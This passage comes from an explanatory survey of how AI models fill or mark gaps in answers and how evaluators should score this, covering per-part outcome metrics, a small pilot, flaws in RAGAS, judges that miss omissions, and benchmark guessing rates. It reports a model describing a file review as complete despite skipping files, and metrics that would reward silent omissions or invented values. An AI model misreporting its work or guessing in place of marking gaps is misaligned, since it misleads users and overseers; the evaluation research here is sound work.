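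However, the Model Spec also has a rule that favors output the user can use immediately, such as code that runs or a finished email, over a partial version that needs more work. This rule is sensible when the model can finish the job. But a grader who applied it to the shop's pricing code could penalize the model for marking the VIP discount as missing and reward it for inventing a value of 0.8.

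Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude can help with part of a task when it won't do all of it. Claude must be open about declining the rest, though it doesn't always have to give reasons, and it mustn't pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best. It should also tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. These rules mainly concern refusals, where the model could answer but chooses not to. The constitution also says that in ordinary work Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do and how confident it is in its conclusions, which covers gaps left because of doubt.

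Neither document specifies how to mark a missing date in the middle of a paragraph, and a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review tests, Claude Fable 5 usually described its review as complete even when it had skipped files. Training that habit away would require a grader to compare the report with the record of what the model had read.

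## Measuring whether gaps are in the right places

To reward good gaps in training, or to compare systems that leave gaps, an evaluator has to decide which gaps were right. This means judging each part of an answer separately, because a model could leave the right number of gaps in the wrong places. Each part has four possible outcomes. In the table, a student asks an admissions assistant about English scores and grade averages. The assistant's material includes the course's required English score, 6.5, but nothing about grades.

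| Outcome | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Answered rightly | You need an English score of 6.5. |
| Answered wrongly | Your 70% average is high enough. |
| Withheld rightly | [My material doesn't cover grade averages] |
| Withheld needlessly | [My material doesn't cover English scores] |

A part also counts as answered wrongly if the material has the answer and the assistant misreports it, for example by giving the score as 5.5. Two error rates measure the placement of gaps:

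gap-filling rate = uncovered parts the model answers / all uncovered parts

over-withholding rate = covered parts the model withholds / all covered parts

An evaluator needs to measure both how often a model withholds answers it could have given correctly and how often it fills gaps it should have left. A model can avoid the first error entirely by answering everything, or the second by answering nothing.

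Suppose the student asks ten questions and the material covers seven of them. System A answers six of the seven correctly and one incorrectly, and leaves gaps for the other three. System B also answers six correctly, but it leaves a gap for the seventh and makes up answers to the three that the material doesn't cover.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered rightly | 6 | 6 |
| Answered wrongly | 1 | 3 |
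| Withheld rightly | 3 | 0 |
| Withheld needlessly | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of ten) | 60% | 60% |
| Gap-filling rate | 0% | 100% |
| Over-withholding rate | 0% | 14% |
| Parts handled correctly | 90% | 60% |

Both systems have the same accuracy, even though System B's only gap is in place of something it could have answered. If each error loses 1 point, System A scores 5 and System B scores 3. If each error loses 3 points, System A scores 3 and System B scores −3.

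The last row adds right answers to right gaps. This total is a convenient summary, but it depends on how many of the questions the material covers. A system that withheld all ten answers would score 30% here, but 90% if the material covered only one of the questions.

Labelling the parts is harder when a model answers from memory, because no document shows which parts it should leave out. The evaluator can have the model answer every part ten times and check the answers. Whether three right answers out of ten justify a gap depends on the penalty for errors, so the evaluator has to set that penalty first. The labels also apply only to that model, since another may correctly answer parts that this one gets wrong.

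### A pilot that grades each part

Mohammadi graded real models this way in the pilot study that the admissions example comes from. Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions, each about UK immigration, studying abroad or software, and paired each with six versions of the reference material, which covered one, two or all three parts. This made 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

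Some of the material makes it easy for the model to draw an unsupported conclusion. In one case, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. According to the material, the applicant must pay and the family has the same entitlement, but the material doesn't describe that entitlement. The model could easily conclude that healthcare is free for all of them.

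Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times with the material alone and five times with an added instruction to use only the material and say when it didn't cover a part. Claude Haiku 4.5 also graded the answers. The percentages exclude parts that a model refused on safety or policy grounds.

| | Haiku, material only | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, material only | Llama, with instruction |
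|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts answered with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts withheld | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

The instruction almost eliminated gap-filling. The high rates without it don't show that the models were unable to avoid gap-filling, because they hadn't been told to stay within the material. Mohammadi also counts a claim as unsupported if it is true but not in the material. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which began to withhold some parts it could have answered.

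Most of the remaining failures were answers that overstated their source. Given the statement that "many job sites prohibit bots", a model answered with a flat "No". Given the statement that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, a model wrote that the score needed is 6.5. A student with a 6.0 might then give up on a programme that would have accepted her. Such an answer is partly right but leaves no gap, so it fits none of the four outcomes, and Mohammadi gives it a separate verdict.

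The test was very small. The 0% is based on 40 different uncovered parts, and one person wrote all the cases and did all the hand labelling. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Haiku 4.5 from 2025, so neither represents today's best models. Haiku scored nearly perfectly with the instruction, so the same cases couldn't distinguish between stronger models. Mohammadi suggests adding harder cases, such as questions whose answers combine two pieces of the material.

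*CLADE* (2026) tested small models on another difficult case, where a page gives only the general category of the answer. For example, the expected answer for the antibiotic moxifloxacin is *Klebsiella* pneumonia, but the page says only that the drug treats pneumonia. Compared with no page, a page with no information about the answer raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, while a page that gave the category raised it by only 14.7. When the models did answer, they were right 84% to 95% of the time if the page named the answer, but only 46% to 59% if it gave just the category. Partial evidence seems to make these models answer more often than they should.

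In a smaller check where the models had no list of options, none of them gave the exact answer from a page that named only the category. They gave the category itself, such as "pneumonia", in 17.5% to 45% of their answers. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether a less specific restatement like this counts as an answer.

### Scores that treat a marked gap as an error

The faithfulness score in RAGAS, a widely used open-source library for evaluating answers based on documents, is the share of an answer's statements that the documents support. Mohammadi found that this score counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported, since no document says so. The admissions example, where the first two statements have support, shows this effect.

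| Third statement | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| My material doesn't cover grade averages. | 2/3 = 67% |
| Your 70% average is high enough. | 2/3 = 67% |
| (left out without a mark) | 2/2 = 100% |

The marked gap scores no better than the guess, and the silent omission gets a perfect score. Training a model on this score would teach it to leave its gaps unmarked.

Mohammadi tested the pilot's judge and RAGAS on 20 answers hand-labelled for whether they contained at least one unsupported claim. The judge agreed with the labels on 19. RAGAS agreed on 15, but only because it gave every answer less than full marks and 15 of them did contain such a claim. No threshold on the RAGAS score separated the other five from these 15. RAGAS measures whether an answer stays within its documents, which is the wrong test when the answer should say that the documents don't cover something.

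Scores from earlier sections have related problems. RegexAcc gives no credit for a hole in code, conformal filtering counts an empty answer as a success, and the information measure for Selective Abstraction doesn't distinguish marked gaps from unmarked ones.

The results also depend on the judge. Mohammadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, regrade the same answers. The table shows the share of parts that each judge marked as correctly handled.

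| Answers from | Haiku 4.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, material only | 54% | 30% |
| Llama, material only | 44% | 32% |
| Haiku, with instruction | 99% | 90% |
| Llama, with instruction | 87% | 81% |

With the material only, Haiku was 10 percentage points ahead of Llama when Haiku graded the answers, but 2 points behind when Sonnet graded them, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the change came from unsupported additions. In the covered parts that Haiku answered without the instruction, Haiku found such additions in 25% and Sonnet found them in 56%. For Llama's answers, Haiku found them in 26% and Sonnet in 41%. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own answers, but Haiku and Llama also write differently, and the pilot can't separate these explanations.

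The main finding, that the instruction reduces gap-filling, holds up much better. According to Sonnet, gap-filling fell from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

Hand checks help explain why some results depended on the judge and others didn't. People and models can usually tell whether a part has an answer, but they find it much harder to tell whether the answer slightly overstates its source. In the first check, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts, a kappa of 0.89. Both disagreements involved an extra claim added to an answer, which the grading rules didn't yet cover. After Mohammadi added a verdict for this, agreement fell to 18 of 30. Of the 12 disagreements, five were Mohammadi's own mistakes, three were clear misses by the judge and four were borderline. With clearer rules, agreement in the last check was 20 of 30 for Haiku and 22 of 30 for Sonnet.

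### Why judges miss omissions

If an answer leaves something out without a mark, a judge model may not notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* measured this with notes on medical consultations. The researchers corrected each note against a transcript, then made copies with one flaw each. Some copies lacked a fact, while others contained an added or altered one. A judge then scored the correct note and its flawed copy separately. The measure is

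share of pairs where the flawed copy scores lower + half the share of ties

A judge that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The best of eight judge designs scored the copy with a missing fact lower in 43% of pairs and gave both copies the same score in 41%, so its result was 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63.

The eight designs varied in whether they checked for completeness, whether they gave a score or a yes-or-no answer, and whether the researchers asked them once or eight times. Their results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 on missing facts.

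Even 0.63 overstates how useful the judge is, because someone checking a real note has no perfect copy to compare it with. When grading single notes, the same judge design flagged 8.3% of those with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers' explanation, similar to the one Fu and colleagues gave for missing lines, is that an omission leaves the judge nothing to point to. Rewording the prompts and searching automatically for better ones didn't solve the problem with judges limited to short answers. Several of the changes made the judges flag more notes, including complete ones.

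The researchers' remedy was to list the facts in the transcript first and then check whether each one appears in the note. They did this in two ways. One uses separate steps to extract the facts, grade their importance and look for each in the note, and it flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The other puts the whole procedure into a single prompt and lets the model reason at greater length. If each consultation has one note, the single prompt costs about a tenth as much per note.

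| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flags | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flags | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flags | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

Both methods are improvements, but they still miss most omissions. They do worst when a removed fact also appears elsewhere in the note. In those cases, the single prompt flagged 4 of 57 notes and the separate steps flagged none.

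Averaging the checks into one score loses much of their benefit. With about 38 facts per note, complete notes contained 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. A note that scores 93% might be missing a minor detail or a drug allergy. At the same false alarm rate, a threshold on the average score found 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts found 20.6%.

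The test may favour this remedy, because the researchers also built their flawed notes from lists of facts. But a simpler fact-listing method with its own prompts ranked pairs about as well, which suggests that the benefit is real. The thresholds from the test did not work on notes from commercial products, so anyone using either method would need to set new ones.

Marked gaps should make this kind of checking easier. If an answer contains "[grade averages not in the material]", a judge can search the material for grade averages, which is an ordinary check for something present. That would catch needless gaps, but the judge would still need the fact list to catch silent omissions.

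### How often leading models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests whether current models guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the latest version of its AA-Omniscience test, which has 3,000 questions in fields including law, health and software. A grading model labels each answer correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The company calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

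incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong. The table combines October results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with November results from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

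| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The rate doesn't reflect how many questions a model gets right, but the company's net score does, because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The next table shows approximate results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates and scores. It also includes a score that uses the heavier penalty of 9 from earlier.

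| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 29 |

Of these three models, Opus 5.5 ranks first if the penalty for an error is below about 0.6 points, Carbon if it is between 0.6 and 4, and Argon if it is above 4. The company's ranking uses a penalty of 1, which may be too low for questions about drug doses and too high for a pub quiz.

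In the first version of the test, some models had the same accuracy but differed in how much they guessed, as in the ten-part example. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but their guessing rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, and GPT-5 gave about 49. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The company has since changed the questions, and the old and new scores aren't comparable.

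AA-Omniscience grades whole answers, so it can't show whether a model would put a gap in the right place. Each question asks for a single short item such as a date, name or number, and nothing useful remains if the model leaves it out. The "partial" grade is for answers that are too imprecise, such as 25 when the correct answer is 24.8. A model with a high guessing rate probably fills gaps in longer answers with guesses too, but it could do so at a quite different rate, particularly if it can search for the facts.

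A model that rarely guesses may still leave out facts without marking the gaps. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a different test, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, because it was more likely to omit key facts. Omission is therefore still a problem in current models, and it can get worse with a new release.

### What a sound evaluation would need

An evaluator should start with questions that have several parts and label each part before seeing any answers. Some questions should come with material that covers every part, so that a model can't do well by marking gaps everywhere. Others should include related material that invites a wrong conclusion, as in the health surcharge case. The evaluator should also mark which parts matter most, following written rules. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two models working without such rules hardly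 agreed on how important facts were (kappa 0.18), but two models that used them agreed reasonably well (0.66).

For each part, a test of marked gaps has to record the four outcomes and, unlike Mohammadi's pilot, whether the model marked the gap, whether the mark gives the right reason, and whether the surrounding text reveals or depends on the missing detail. Overstated answers need their own category.

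The results should report gap-filling and over-withholding separately, along with scores at several penalties, so that readers can choose the penalty that suits their use. The test also has to be large enough to estimate these rates precisely. If the true gap-filling rate is 5%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points takes about 450 independent uncovered parts, more than ten times as many as in the pilot. Repeated runs of the same part count only once toward that total.

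Even with perfect labels, an evaluator can only learn whether gaps help anyone by having people use the answers for a task, such as filling in an application form from the admissions assistant's reply. One group could receive a guess about grade averages, and others a flagged guess, a vaguer statement, a marked gap or a silent omission. The evaluator would then count the right, wrong and blank entries on the form and measure how long people took, including any time spent looking things up. The silent-omission group is needed to isolate the effect of the mark itself, which Do and Geyer's study couldn't measure. The same data would show how often people copy a flagged guess and how long a gap takes to fill, both of which the scoring rules for guesses, flags and gaps currently have to assume.

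At least two judge models, preferably from different companies, should grade the answers. Both of Mohammadi's judges were Claude models, so they may share some biases. People should label a random sample without seeing the judges' verdicts, and the evaluator should report agreement separately for each type of verdict. Mohammadi recommends repeating this check whenever the rules or the judge change. The human labelers should also work from a list of facts, since people miss omissions too. In one study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, doctors reviewing AI-written messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, and roughly the same share of planted errors.

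Before testing a model, the evaluator can try the scoring on three simple programs. One answers every part, one leaves every part blank, and one answers every part but adds "[some details may be missing]" each time. If any of them scores higher than a system that answers most covered parts and marks most uncovered ones, the scoring needs to change.
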